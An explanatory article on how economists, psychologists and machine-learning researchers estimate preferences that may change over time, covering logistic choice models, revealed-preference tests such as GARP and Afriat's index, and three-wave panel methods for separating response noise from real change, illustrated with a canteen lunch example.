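# Estimating human preferences that change: models, measurements and limits

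## What a preference is and why choices differ over time

A preference is a person's ranking of options. For example, a person may rank salad above a burger, or a safe savings account above shares. Economists estimate preferences to predict what people will buy and to judge whether a policy leaves them better off. Psychologists measure them to explain why individuals differ, and engineers estimate them so that recommendation systems and AI assistants produce what users want. All of them rely on people's choices and their answers to questions, which is difficult because a person who faces the same options twice often chooses differently the second time.

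A person might pick the salad in the office canteen on Monday and the burger on Friday, even though both dishes are available on both days. Their tastes may have changed during the week, but there are also more ordinary explanations. An analyst who wants to estimate preferences from these choices has to decide how much of the difference to attribute to each.

### Preference, utility and choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone and compares one thing with another. "She ranks the salad above the burger" expresses a preference, but "the salad is good" does not. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman, 2024) adds that the evaluation is total, meaning that it includes everything the person considers relevant. A person can enjoy the burger more and still prefer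 the salad because they also consider health and price.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. Under that definition, the person in the canteen preferred the salad on Monday and the burger on Friday, and it makes no sense to ask whether either choice was a mistake. Economists have largely not gone that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and there are good reasons to distinguish preference from choice. People have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as which prize their lottery ticket will win. And many choices, such as what to study, depend on beliefs about what will follow as well as on what the person values. The dispute continues (Hausman was replying to three critics, Erik Angner, Francesco Guala and Johanna Thoma). But separating noise from change requires some version of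 the mental definition, in which a preference is a ranking that may or may not show in what the person chooses or says.

Utilities represent the ranking as numbers, with a higher number for an option the person prefers. On their own, the numbers show only the order, so salad 2 and burger 1 describe the same preference as salad 200 and burger 1. To link utilities to behaviour, an analyst needs a choice model, which is an assumed rule that gives the probability of each choice from the utilities. The simplest rule is that people always take the option with the highest utility. Under that rule, an analyst who sees a switch from salad to burger must conclude that the utilities changed (or that the two dishes were exactly tied), but a switch alone is far too little evidence for that.

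### Four explanations of the same two lunches

A person who picks different dishes on two days may have wanted the same thing both times. They may have been distracted or taken whichever dish was nearer, and when two dishes appeal almost equally, the choice depends a lot on chance. Variation that reflects no difference in what the person wants is called response noise, and there can be a good deal of it. *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences* (Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos, 2016) describes an experiment, published by John Hey in 2001, in which 53 students chose between the same 100 pairs of lotteries five times, with a few days between sessions. The most consistent student gave differing answers on 3 of the pairs, and the least consistent on 48. A few days leave little time for tastes to change, though moods could have differed between sessions.

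A context effect is a difference in choice that comes from how someone describes, prices or arranges the options. For example, the canteen may have moved the burgers to the front of the counter on Friday. The other options on offer can also affect a choice. In the encyclopedia's example, a dinner guest named Erna politely takes nothing when the fruit basket holds a single apple, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. An observer who recorded only "apple" and "nothing" would report a reversal, even though Erna likes apples just as much in both cases. How a researcher asks the question also affects the result. In *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, Holzmeister and Stefan measured the same people's attitudes to risk with four common methods and got considerably different estimates.

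Choices also vary with passing states, which are temporary conditions such as hunger or mood that alter what people want and then fade. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack to be delivered a week later. People chose between fruit and junk food such as chocolate bars and crisps. Half chose right after lunch and half late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry, and the researchers split each half again by the time of day the snack would arrive. Hungry people asked for more junk food, even though the snack was a week away. When the researchers came back and let everyone choose afresh, people took far more junk food than they had asked for. The finding about advance requests is a problem for estimating preferences from surveys, because people's hunger when they were asked affected their answers about a the following week's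 snack.

A lasting change in preference remains after the situation that caused it has ended. For example, someone grows tired of a favourite mustard and prefers another brand from then on. A change in belief can have the same effect. A person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes fluoride prevents cavities may well abandon the preference if she stops believing it. In the canteen, learning that the salad dressing has more calories than the burger could permanently change what someone orders, even though they care about health as much as before.

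These explanations lead to different predictions if the canteen offers the choice again, provided someone records both the menu and the person's appetite. Suppose the burgers were at the front on Friday and the person was hungrier than on Monday.

| Explanation of the switch | Monday's menu, Monday's appetite | Friday's menu, Monday's appetite | Monday's menu, Friday's appetite |
|---|---|---|---|
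| Response noise | Either dish, in the usual proportions | Either dish, in the usual proportions | Either dish, in the usual proportions |
| Context effect | Salad | Burger | Salad |
| Passing state | Salad | Salad | Burger |
| Lasting change | Burger | Burger | Burger |

The entries are tendencies, since every choice includes some noise. A single repeat is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change, because a person whose choices are half random will quite often take the burger again anyway. One cause of a changed choice can also lead to another. For example, a run of hungry Fridays might create a habit of ordering burgers that continues when the person is no longer hungry.

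### The logistic choice model

How much switching should noise produce by itself? The usual way to answer is the logistic choice model, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. If the salad has utility $u_A$ and the burger $u_B$, the probability that the person takes the salad is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(u_A-u_B))}$$

One way to derive the formula is to assume that each time the person chooses, a random error is added to each dish's utility, and the person takes the dish with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the result is exactly the logistic formula. The formula depends only on the difference between the utilities, so *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) groups models of this type under the name of Gustav Fechner, who founded the measurement of sensation in the nineteenth century.

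If a person values the salad 0.5 more than the burger, they choose the salad with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 62%, and the burger with probability 38%. Over two independent lunches, the chance of salad then burger is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 23.5%, and burger then salad is equally likely. The two choices therefore differ about 47% of the time, even though the person's preference never changes.

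| Utility gap | Chance of taking the preferred dish | Chance that two lunches differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 47% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |

When two options are close, one switch is hardly any evidence that the preference has changed, because the 47% chance of a switch is barely below the 50% that coin flips would give. With a gap of 3, a switch is much rarer and deserves a closer look. Under the same model, someone with a gap of 2 on every pair of lotteries would give five identical answers to about 53 of the 100 questions, which is close to the record of the least steady of Hey's students. This is a rough check because real pairs differ in their gaps, but it shows that a rather unsteady record is compatible with a preference that does not change.

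In machine learning, the same rule is called Boltzmann rationality. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the most common choice model in the field, used among other things to learn from people's direct comparisons between options. This version multiplies the utilities by an extra number, β. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person almost always takes the better option. Choices depend only on β times the gap in utility, so no amount of choice data can show which of the two has changed. This is called an identification problem. If someone goes from taking the salad 62% of the time to 73%, the gap may have doubled from 0.5 to 1, or the person may like both dishes as much as before and choose more carefully. *Time Will Tell* (2018) shows more generally that nobody can infer the structure of preferences from choices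 without assumptions about the structure of the noise. It also shows that, under certain conditions, data on how long people take to choose can replace those assumptions.

The logistic model makes the strong assumption that noise is the same for every pair of options. *Is Complexity the Problem?* gives the example of two laptops that differ only in colour. Even a shopper who struggles to value either laptop should find them easy to compare and choose with little randomness. A salad and a burger differ in taste, price, health and how full they leave a person, so they are harder to compare and the choice may be noisier at the same utility gap. If a person often switches between the two dishes, an analyst could infer a small utility gap when the switching reflects how hard they are to compare.

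Variation in choices is even harder to interpret when data from many people are pooled. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) distinguishes randomness that arises because different people want different things from randomness within one person who faces the same problem again. If 62% of the lunches sold in a canteen every week are salads, each customer could be like the 62% person above, in which case 47% of them would switch between any two days. Alternatively, 62% of the customers could eat only salad and the rest only burgers, in which case nobody would ever switch. The sales records would look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires repeated observations of the same people.

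### Three things "stable preferences" can mean

The steady canteen total is one of several things people can mean when they say that preferences are stable. They can also mean that individuals keep their order relative to one another, so that the keenest burger eater at twenty is still the keenest at fifty. They can mean that the group average stays the same. Or they can mean that each individual stays the same, a much stronger claim that implies the other two. Personality psychologists call the corresponding measures rank-order stability, mean-level change and individual-level change. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) sets out the research question that goes with each.

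Three people's scores are enough to distinguish the meanings. Ana, Ben and Carl rate their liking for burgers from 0 to 10, and again a year later. The last three columns show three possible results for the second rating.

| | First rating | Everyone moves up | Extremes move inward | Order reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Ben | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Carl | 8 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
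| Correlation with first rating | | 1 | 1 | −1 |

When everyone's rating rises by two points, the order stays the same and the correlation between the two ratings is 1, even though every person's rating has changed. When the highest and lowest ratings move toward the middle, the order and the average stay the same, even though two of the three people have changed their ratings. In the last column, someone looking only at the average would see no change.

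The same thing happens in real data. *Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of intelligence. People keep their rank within their generation for decades, even though a night without sleep lowers performance and reasoning declines with age. Damian and colleagues compared the personality traits of 1,795 Americans in adolescence and fifty years later. The rank-order correlation was 0.31 after correction for measurement error, the average trait had moved by half a standard deviation, and between 20% and 60% of people, depending on the trait, had changed by more than measurement error could explain. The study measured traits such as conscientiousness, not preferences between options, but it shows how rank order, averages and individual change can give different answers for the same people. Averages can also hide change over shorter periods. Nguyen, Syed and DeYoung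 (2022), in *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, followed American college students for a year and a half and found little movement in the group means but significant differences in how individuals changed. In *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022), which draws on daily measurements of 2,266 people, patience and risk aversion moved from day to day while the averages looked stable from one survey wave to the next.

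Economists and psychologists have sometimes misunderstood each other because they mean different things by a "stable" preference. *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* (Schildberg-Hörisch, 2018) concludes that individual attitudes to risk are moderately stable, but not stable enough for the standard economic assumption that each person's preference stays fixed. Schildberg-Hörisch proposes that economists adopt the psychologists' meaning, in which people largely keep their rank relative to one another while their own tolerance for risk may change with age, a crisis or a bad day.

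### Fixed tastes or tastes in the making

If a person's preferences can change, an analyst also needs to describe how. Preference dynamics are the rule by which a person's current preferences and what happens to the person determine their later preferences. In the canteen example, a toy rule might be that each burger a person eats adds 0.1 to their utility for burgers. Someone who starts with the salad 0.5 ahead chooses it 62% of the time. After ten burgers, the burger is 0.5 ahead and the person chooses the salad 38% of the time. Random variation in choices would hide this change for a long time. Even if the salad's share dropped from 62% to 38% overnight, an analyst would need about 30 lunches before the drop and 30 after it for the difference to reach two standard errors, the customary threshold for ruling out chance.

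The assumption that preferences never change is also a model of how they behave over time, and it has serious defenders. On this view, tastes are fixed and exist before anyone measures them. George Stigler and Gary Becker made the best-known case for it in 1977, attributing apparent changes of taste to changes in prices and incomes. Every lunch a person has ever bought is then evidence about the same ranking, and old data are as useful as new. On the rival view, people make and remake their tastes by choosing and living. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that reasons come without weights and that a person assigns the weights while deciding. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values. If they are right, last year's lunches may reflect a ranking that the person no longer has, and a canteen manager who tests demand by putting burgers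 at the front for a month may make customers like burgers more.

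## Can one fixed preference explain a person's choices?

Stigler and Becker's view that tastes stay fixed has consequences that an analyst can check against a record of purchases. If a person's tastes never change and they always buy what they like best among the things they can afford, they will never make certain combinations of purchases. Economists can test for those combinations whatever the person's tastes are. Unlike the logistic choice model, the basic tests allow for no noise, so a single mistaken purchase can make a person fail them.

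### Revealed preference and Afriat's theorem

Samuelson's 1938 proposal compares what a person buys with what they could have bought instead. If someone buys one basket of goods when they could have had another for the same money or less, economists say the first basket is "revealed preferred" to the second. Someone with fixed preferences should not later buy the second basket when the first costs less than the second.

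Suppose a canteen customer buys lunches for two weeks, and the prices of the two dishes swap over the weekend.

| | Price of a salad | Price of a burger | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week one | 1 | 2 | 1 salad, 2 burgers | 5 | 4 |
| Week two | 2 | 1 | 2 salads, 1 burger | 5 | 4 |

In week one the customer could have bought week two's lunches for 4 and spent the remaining 1 on more food. If they would rather have more food than less, they must have strictly preferred one salad and two burgers to two salads and one burger. In week two they could have bought week one's lunches with money left over, so by the same reasoning they strictly preferred two salads and one burger, and no single ranking can include both preferences.

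A contradiction can also run through a chain of purchases. With three or more goods, a shopper might reveal a preference for basket A over B in one month, B over C in another and C over A in a third, without any two months conflicting by themselves. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of every length. An analyst needs only the prices $p_i$ and the basket $x_i$ that the person bought in each period $i$. Basket $x_i$ is directly revealed preferred to $x_j$ if $x_j$ would have cost no more at the time:

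$$p_i \cdot x_j \le p_i \cdot x_i$$

GARP requires that if a chain of such comparisons leads from $x_i$ to $x_j$, then $x_i$ cost at least as much as $x_j$ when the person bought $x_j$.

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that this kind of consistency is all that a fixed preference requires of a finite record. If the record satisfies GARP, there is a well-behaved utility function under which every purchase was the best one affordable. If the record fails, there is none. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give the version that a computer can check. The record passes if the analyst can find a utility $U_i$ for each purchase, and a positive value $\lambda_i$ for an extra unit of money in each period, such that for every pair of periods

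$$U_i \le U_j + \lambda_j\, p_j \cdot (x_i - x_j)$$

For the two weeks of lunches, the inequalities are $U_2 \le U_1 - \lambda_1$ and $U_1 \le U_2 - \lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible when $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both positive.

The record would pass if the customer had instead bought three salads and one burger in week one. That basket also costs 5 at week-one prices, but it would have cost 7 in week two, so the customer could not have bought it again. The numbers $U_1 = 1$, $U_2 = 0$ and $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ then satisfy both inequalities.

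Passing the test proves that one fixed preference could have produced the record, but often doesn't identify that preference. *Revealed Price Preference* (Deb, Kitamura and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a shopper who buys 3 units of fresh produce and 1 of pizza when each cost 1 per unit. When the price of produce rises to 2, she buys 1 unit of produce and 4 of pizza. On each trip, the other basket would have cost more than she spent, so neither is revealed preferred to the other. Utility functions that fit her purchases can rank either basket higher.

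### Afriat's efficiency index

A pass-or-fail test treats a customer who wasted a penny the same as one who wasted half their money. In 1972 Afriat proposed a measure of how badly a record fails, the critical cost efficiency index. The analyst picks a number $e$ between 0 and 1 and counts $x_i$ as revealed preferred to $x_j$ only if $x_j$ would have fitted into a fraction $e$ of what the person spent:

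$$p_i \cdot x_j \le e\,(p_i \cdot x_i)$$

The index is the largest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear. In the lunch example, the customer spent 5 each week and the other basket cost 4. At $e = 0.8$ the reduced budget is exactly 4, and a customer who liked the two baskets equally could have made both purchases. At any higher $e$, such as 0.9, where the reduced budget is 4.5, money is left over after buying the other basket, so the contradiction remains. The index is therefore 0.8, which can be read as meaning that the customer could have got the same satisfaction while spending up to 20% less.

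The index measures the size of the contradiction in money but doesn't identify its cause. Suppose the customer's preferences never changed, and in week one they meant to order three salads and one burger but got the order wrong. The corrected record would pass, so one mistake is enough to explain the failure. Alternatively, suppose the customer made no mistakes but their tastes changed over the weekend. With $s$ salads and $b$ burgers, let their utility be $s^{0.2}b^{0.8}$ in week one and $s^{0.8}b^{0.2}$ in week two. To maximize it, they would spend 20% of the budget on salads and 80% on burgers in week one, and the reverse in week two, which gives exactly the purchases in the table. Both explanations fit the same purchases perfectly, so the index is 0.8 either way.

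*Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) does not try to settle whether a violation reflects a change of preference. It notes that nobody can observe such a change, whereas describing the violation as wasted money requires only data on prices and purchases. This approach is reasonable for measuring the quality of decisions, but less helpful for judging whether last year's purchases are still a guide to this year's tastes.

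### Scores in experiments and shops

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) ran one of the largest experiments of this kind, reported in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, with 1,182 Dutch adults. Each participant made 25 decisions about how to divide points between two accounts. The computer then picked one of the accounts with equal probability, and the participant kept the points in it. The exchange rate between the accounts acted as a price and varied from one decision to the next. The average index was 0.881, which means budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a participant's contradictions. In an earlier laboratory study with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.954, even though each participant made 50 decisions and so had more chances to contradict themselves.

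Tastes have little time to change during 25 decisions about money, so most of the 12% probably comes from something else. Choi and colleagues list several possible causes: mistakes in calculating or clicking, rules of thumb that save effort, and some unrecorded factor that affects what people want and varies between decisions. The 12% gives a rough idea of how inconsistent people can be without any lasting change in preference. A household with an index of 0.88 over several years may have changed its tastes, but the index alone is poor evidence that it did.

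A high score does not guarantee good decisions either. A participant who puts every point in the same account every time scores a perfect 1, because someone who cared only about that account would do the same. But the accounts were equally likely to pay, so putting more points in the account where they cost more is a mistake whatever a person thinks about risk. When the researchers also counted those choices as inconsistencies, the average score fell to 0.733.

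Household purchases involve familiar goods and real needs, but researchers have far less control over them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, obtained the records of 6,144 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain who had bought meat and vegetables in each of 24 consecutive months. They recruited 1,055 of these customers for an experiment with 22 decisions much like the Dutch ones. Consistency in the supermarket was uncorrelated with consistency in the experiment on all four indices they tried.

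That casts doubt on the idea that these scores measure a general ability to decide well. Choi and colleagues had some evidence for this idea, since participants whose index was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19% more household wealth, after allowing for income and education. Chen and colleagues also found moderate correlations between scores on experimental tasks about risk, generosity and food among another 302 customers. But in the supermarket data, correlations between scores for different types of food and different periods were generally low. Supermarket choices were also more random than those in the experiments, and their consistency varied with the season, the time of day and discounts. Experiments hold such influences constant, while shopping records mix them with the customer's tastes.

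Household records can also combine the preferences of more than one person. In *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2017) tested Spanish households against a stricter model, in which people also plan consistently over time. After allowing for errors in reported spending, they rejected the model for couples but could not reject it for people living alone. Aguiar and Kashaev suggest that the couples' apparent inconsistency comes from combining two people's preferences. If so, a couple's purchases could fail the test even when neither partner's preferences have changed.

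Most records also cover only some of what people buy. Deb and colleagues note that applying GARP to groceries alone assumes that a person's ranking of grocery baskets does not depend on anything else they consume. A customer who starts getting free lunches at work may well buy different food at the weekend. An analyst who sees only the supermarket receipts could mistake the new purchases for a change of taste.

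### Why a test can be easy to pass

Someone choosing at random would probably have passed the two-week test. In week one the customer could have bought anything from no salads to five, spending the rest of the money on burgers. A third of these possible baskets, those with fewer than 1⅔ salads, would have cost less than 5 in week two. Likewise, a third of the possible week-two baskets, those with fewer than 1⅔ burgers, would have cost less than 5 in week one. The choices contradict each other only if both baskets fall in these thirds. If the choices are random, this happens one time in nine, so the customer passes eight times in nine, or about 89% of the time.

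If relative prices barely change while spending does, even that small chance disappears. Suppose that in week two a salad cost 1.10 instead of 1, a burger still cost 2, and the customer spent 6 instead of 5. They could have afforded any of their possible week-one purchases in week two, but no combination costing 6 in week two would have been affordable in week one, so every possible pair of purchases passes. Household data often look like this, because incomes grow and prices tend to rise together.

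The index also cannot fall far when prices vary little. Suppose two dishes are priced at 1 and 1.05, and the prices then swap while spending stays the same. The least consistent customer possible would buy only the more expensive dish each week. At each week's prices, the other week's basket would cost 1/1.05 of the budget, so the index would still be about 0.95. A high score in such data is therefore almost no evidence that a customer's choices are consistent.

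Adding more goods makes the test even easier to pass. In an example by Crawford and Tian, 82% of possible pairs of purchases pass with two goods and about 95% pass with three. They prove that for a fixed number of observations, the share that fails shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices keep varying. Purchases fail only if at least one of them concentrates spending on goods that were relatively cheap in another period. With a hundred goods, there are many more ways to spread a budget widely than to concentrate it on the right few, so almost all possible purchases pass.

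Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, compare a shopper who passes a consistency test after ten trips to a student who guesses through a ten-question exam, since either could pass by chance. They calculate how many observations would reliably reveal a given departure from consistency, assuming that purchases respond smoothly to prices. The calculation requires a limit on how sharply purchases can respond, which they acknowledge is hard to know in practice. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, in *Are Consumers (Approximately) Rational?*, reverse the burden of proof by starting from the hypothesis that the consumer behaves randomly. They conclude that the consumer approximately maximizes utility only if the data provide enough evidence against that hypothesis. Under that standard, a record with hardly any price variation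 would not be evidence for or against utility maximization.

### Measuring a change of taste

If no single fixed preference can explain a person's recorded choices, and the analyst has good reason to believe that tastes changed, the analyst can ask how large the change must have been. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) applied this approach to smoking in the United Kingdom between 1980 and 2000 in *Prices versus preferences*. Over that period, the relative price of tobacco rose a lot, and so did public awareness that smoking causes heart disease. The study tested whether the price alone could explain the fall in smoking.

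Their model gives each person a fixed utility function $v$ plus a term for tobacco that can change in each period:

$$u_t(q) = v(q) + \alpha_t q_1$$

Here $q$ is everything the person buys, $q_1$ is the quantity of tobacco, and $\alpha_t$ is the shift in the marginal utility of tobacco (the utility of a little more tobacco). The method finds the values of $\alpha_t$ with the smallest sum of squares for which the purchases satisfy a version of Afriat's inequalities. If every $\alpha_t$ can be zero, a fixed preference can explain the purchases. Dividing $\alpha_t$ by the value of money $\lambda_t$ gives the change in what the person would pay for a little more tobacco.

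Suppose the canteen customer's taste for salads grew, so that in week two they would pay an extra $w$ for each one. For the fixed part of their preferences, a salad then effectively costs $2 - w$. The two salads and a burger they bought cost $5 - 2w$, while one salad and two burgers cost $4 - w$. If $w$ is greater than 1, their purchase is no longer the more expensive option, and the contradiction disappears. It also disappears if the customer instead came to like burgers less, and would pay over 1 less for each. The analyst can't tell from the purchases which dish the customer changed their mind about, so they have to decide that in advance.

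The researchers had outside reasons for choosing tobacco. Their spending survey covers different households each year, so they could not follow individuals. Instead they followed light, moderate and heavy smokers in two education groups, all aged 25 to 35 in 1980, and assumed that changing tastes did not alter people's order within each group. They also set each budget at just enough to buy the previous period's basket, which avoids tests that nobody can fail.

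Price alone could not explain the fall in smoking for any of the groups. The shift away from tobacco was larger for people with more education, and the difference was statistically significant among light and moderate smokers but not among heavy smokers. In several periods, less educated heavy smokers showed no significant shift. The tastes of people who both smoked and drank heavily changed very little. Part of the gap between groups may predate 1980, however, because Adams and colleagues measured every group against the tastes of the same starting group. The shift also includes changes in belief, such as learning that smoking causes heart disease.

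The researchers prove that the method has a more basic limit. If the quantity of one good is different in every period, a changing taste for that good can explain any record. Finding that a shift in the taste for tobacco fits the data is therefore no evidence that the shift happened. The smallest shift that fits is a useful lower bound for someone who already accepts the model and rules out error, but the true shift could be much larger.

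Purchases are more likely to contradict a model that restricts when tastes can change. *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media* (Aprem and Krishnamurthy, 2016) allows the utility function to jump only once, at an unknown date. Before that date the utility is $v(x)$, and from then on it is $v(x)$ plus a fixed amount for each unit of each good. For each possible date, the analyst calculates the smallest error that would make the purchases fit the model, then picks the date with the lowest error. With only two observations, a jump between them can explain any purchases, so the method needs a longer record.

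The test for a fixed preference was tried on data from a 2005 fantasy market run by Yahoo, in which players traded shares in technologies according to how often people searched for them. The April data for two wireless standards, WiFi and WiMAX, failed the test. The first 17 days passed, and the method dated the change to 18 April, about when Intel announced a WiMAX chip. This match is encouraging, but it is only one event. The data were also daily average prices across many traders, so the "preference" that changed belonged to a market. The players may simply have updated their beliefs about what people would search for.

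### Preferences and decision procedures

All these methods must deal with two unknowns behind a person's choices: what the person wants and how they turn wants into choices, which may involve careful comparison, habit, guesswork or mistakes. In 2018, machine learning research by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that many combinations of a preference and a decision procedure produce exactly the same behaviour, so even knowing what someone would do in every situation does not single out the right combination. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because some absurd combinations are about as simple as any.

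At least four explanations of this type fit the two weeks of lunches. They differ in what they predict the customer would buy if week one's prices came back.

| What the customer wants | How the customer chooses | Purchase if week one's prices return |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly burgers in week one, mostly salads from week two | Buys the best affordable lunches | 4 salads, half a burger |
| The same thing throughout | Buys the best affordable lunches, but got week one's order wrong | 3 salads, 1 burger |
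| Anything at all | Buys two of the dearer dish and one of the cheaper | 1 salad, 2 burgers |
| The exact opposite of the top row | Spends the whole budget on the worst lunches | 4 salads, half a burger |

An analyst can try varying the situation, as in the last column. A third week at the old prices would help considerably to distinguish a change of taste from a mistake or a rule of thumb. But no number of extra weeks would distinguish the top row from the bottom one, because a customer who has the opposite preferences and always picks the option they like least will make the same choices as the customer in the top row. The bottom row is silly, but an analyst who rejects it is using knowledge about people that did not come from the purchases.

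Most researchers accept this and restrict the decision procedure. GARP assumes that people choose without error, while the logistic model assumes a particular pattern of noise. The result can depend on which restriction is used. Aguiar and Kashaev reanalysed an experiment in which most participants fail the standard test. When they allowed participants to misperceive prices, with errors that average out to zero, they could no longer reject the hypothesis that everyone was maximizing a fixed utility function. When they analysed the same choices but allowed only errors in carrying out those choices, they strongly rejected it.

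An experimenter can sometimes justify a restriction by designing a situation in which one choice is clearly wrong. The Dutch experiment did this with two equally likely accounts, so nobody who preferred more money to less had a reason to favour the expensive one. From such choices, an analyst can learn something about how a person decides without first knowing their attitude to risk. Everyday purchases rarely include a choice that is so clearly wrong, and a person who chooses carelessly between accounts may be careful when buying lunch.

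*Time Will Tell* showed that response times can replace some assumptions about noise, because people tend to decide faster when they like one option much more than the other. An analyst still has to assume that link between time and strength of preference. Slow choices are not necessarily careful ones, and Choi and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.075) between how long their participants took and how consistent they were.

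The analyst can also ask people why they chose as they did. If the canteen customer says they misread the menu in week one, that suggests a mistake, and if they say they are sick of burgers, that suggests a change of taste. The tobacco study used surveys in a similar way. The share of people who said that smoking causes heart disease rose from 26% in 1984 to 81% in 1996, which makes a real shift away from tobacco more believable than the spending data alone would. But answers are also behaviour that the analyst has to interpret, because people may misremember why they chose something or make up a sensible reason afterwards. Using stated reasons therefore requires a further assumption about how well people know and report their own motives.

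## Separating response noise, passing states and lasting change

Researchers who want to know whether preferences change often ask the same people the same question more than once. A survey that does this is a panel, and each round of interviews is a wave. Researchers usually summarize the results with the test-retest correlation, which is the correlation across people between their answers in two waves. Suppose canteen customers rate their liking for burgers twice, a year apart, and the ratings correlate at only 0.5. Many of them may have changed their tastes, but noise in their answers could produce the same correlation even if nobody's tastes changed.

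### How noise lowers a correlation

Suppose each rating $X_t$ is the sum of how much the person really likes burgers at the time, $T_t$, and a random error, $e_t$:

$$X_t = T_t + e_t$$

The reliability of the ratings is the share of the differences between people that comes from real liking:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

If real liking and the errors both have a variance of 4, the reliability is 0.5. This year's errors have nothing to do with last year's, so they spread the ratings out in each wave without making the two waves any more alike. Long (2025), in *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use*, gives the result as a product:

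$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{reliability} \times \text{stability}$$

Stability here is the correlation between people's real liking in one wave and in the next. An observed correlation of 0.5 could come from ratings with a reliability of 0.5 and customers who all kept their places relative to one another, or from perfect ratings and a stability of 0.5, which would mean a lot of real change. Interviewing more people does not solve this identification problem, because two waves give only one correlation from which to estimate both reliability and stability.

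A researcher could ask people for the same ratings again after a few days, before their tastes have time to change, and treat the correlation between the two sets of ratings as the reliability. But people may remember their first answers and repeat them, which would make the ratings look more reliable than they are.

### Heise's three-wave method

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed how a third wave can separate noise from change. Random error lowers the correlation between any two waves by the same factor, however far apart they are, whereas real change builds up over time. Write $R$ for reliability, $s_{12}$ for the stability between waves one and two, and $s_{23}$ for the stability between waves two and three. Under Heise's assumptions, the three observed correlations are

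$$r_{12} = R\,s_{12} \qquad r_{23} = R\,s_{23} \qquad r_{13} = R\,s_{12}\,s_{23}$$

Three equations are enough to solve for three unknowns:

$$R = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{23}}{r_{13}} \qquad s_{12} = \frac{r_{13}}{r_{23}} \qquad s_{23} = \frac{r_{13}}{r_{12}}$$

Suppose the burger ratings correlate at 0.5 between neighbouring waves and at 0.45 between the first and the third. The reliability is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.45, or 0.56, and the stability between neighbouring waves is 0.45 / 0.5, or 0.90. The first and third waves would also correlate at 0.5 if noise were the only cause of disagreement, and at 0.25 if real change were the only cause. The observed 0.45 is much closer to 0.5, so noise explains most of the disagreement between waves.

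In *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, Hout and Hastings (2012) applied the method to 265 items in the General Social Survey, a large American survey that interviewed the same people in 2006, 2008 and 2010. Answers about facts such as age and education had a median reliability of 0.92. The median for attitudes was 0.66, so people's answers to a typical attitude question would correlate at only about 0.66 between interviews even if nobody had changed their mind.

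### What breaks the three-wave method

Heise's formulas assume that reliability is the same in every wave and that errors are unrelated to each other and to people's true preferences. If someone remembers an old answer and repeats it for consistency, the same error appears in two waves, which breaks the assumption that errors are unrelated to each other.

The method also makes a Markov assumption, which means that real liking in wave three depends only on real liking in wave two and on new influences. Hout and Hastings suspect that the 2007–09 recession made this assumption false for questions about work. People without a job in 2008 were probably more likely to find one by 2010 if they had been working in 2006, so their 2006 answers would help predict their 2010 answers even after accounting for their 2008 answers.

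The same problem arises whenever people return to an old preference. A customer who gives up burgers for a diet and later goes back to them will have similar ratings in waves one and three, with a real dip in wave two. Such returns raise $r_{13}$ relative to the other correlations, so the formulas count the dip as noise and give a reliability that is too low and a stability that is too high. In Long's example, neighbouring waves correlate at 0.65 and the outer waves at 0.60, which gives a reliability of 0.70 and a stability of 0.92. If the true reliability were 0.9, the stability between neighbouring waves would be only 0.72.

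Long suspects that this has happened in research on media use, where three-wave estimates of stability are around 0.9. Other studies have linked changes in a person's media use to changes in their political polarization and participation, which would be surprising if most of the measured changes in media use were reporting errors. This evidence is suggestive, but Long acknowledges that it is arguably circular to conclude that variation is real because it produces the expected results.

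The estimates can be imprecise even when the assumptions hold. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999) shows that their sampling error can be very large, especially when stability is low, and that minor violations of the Markov assumption can bias them badly. With 400 canteen customers, a correlation of 0.45 has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way. Even if both neighbouring correlations were exactly 0.5, the estimated stability could then be anywhere from 0.74 to an impossible 1.06.

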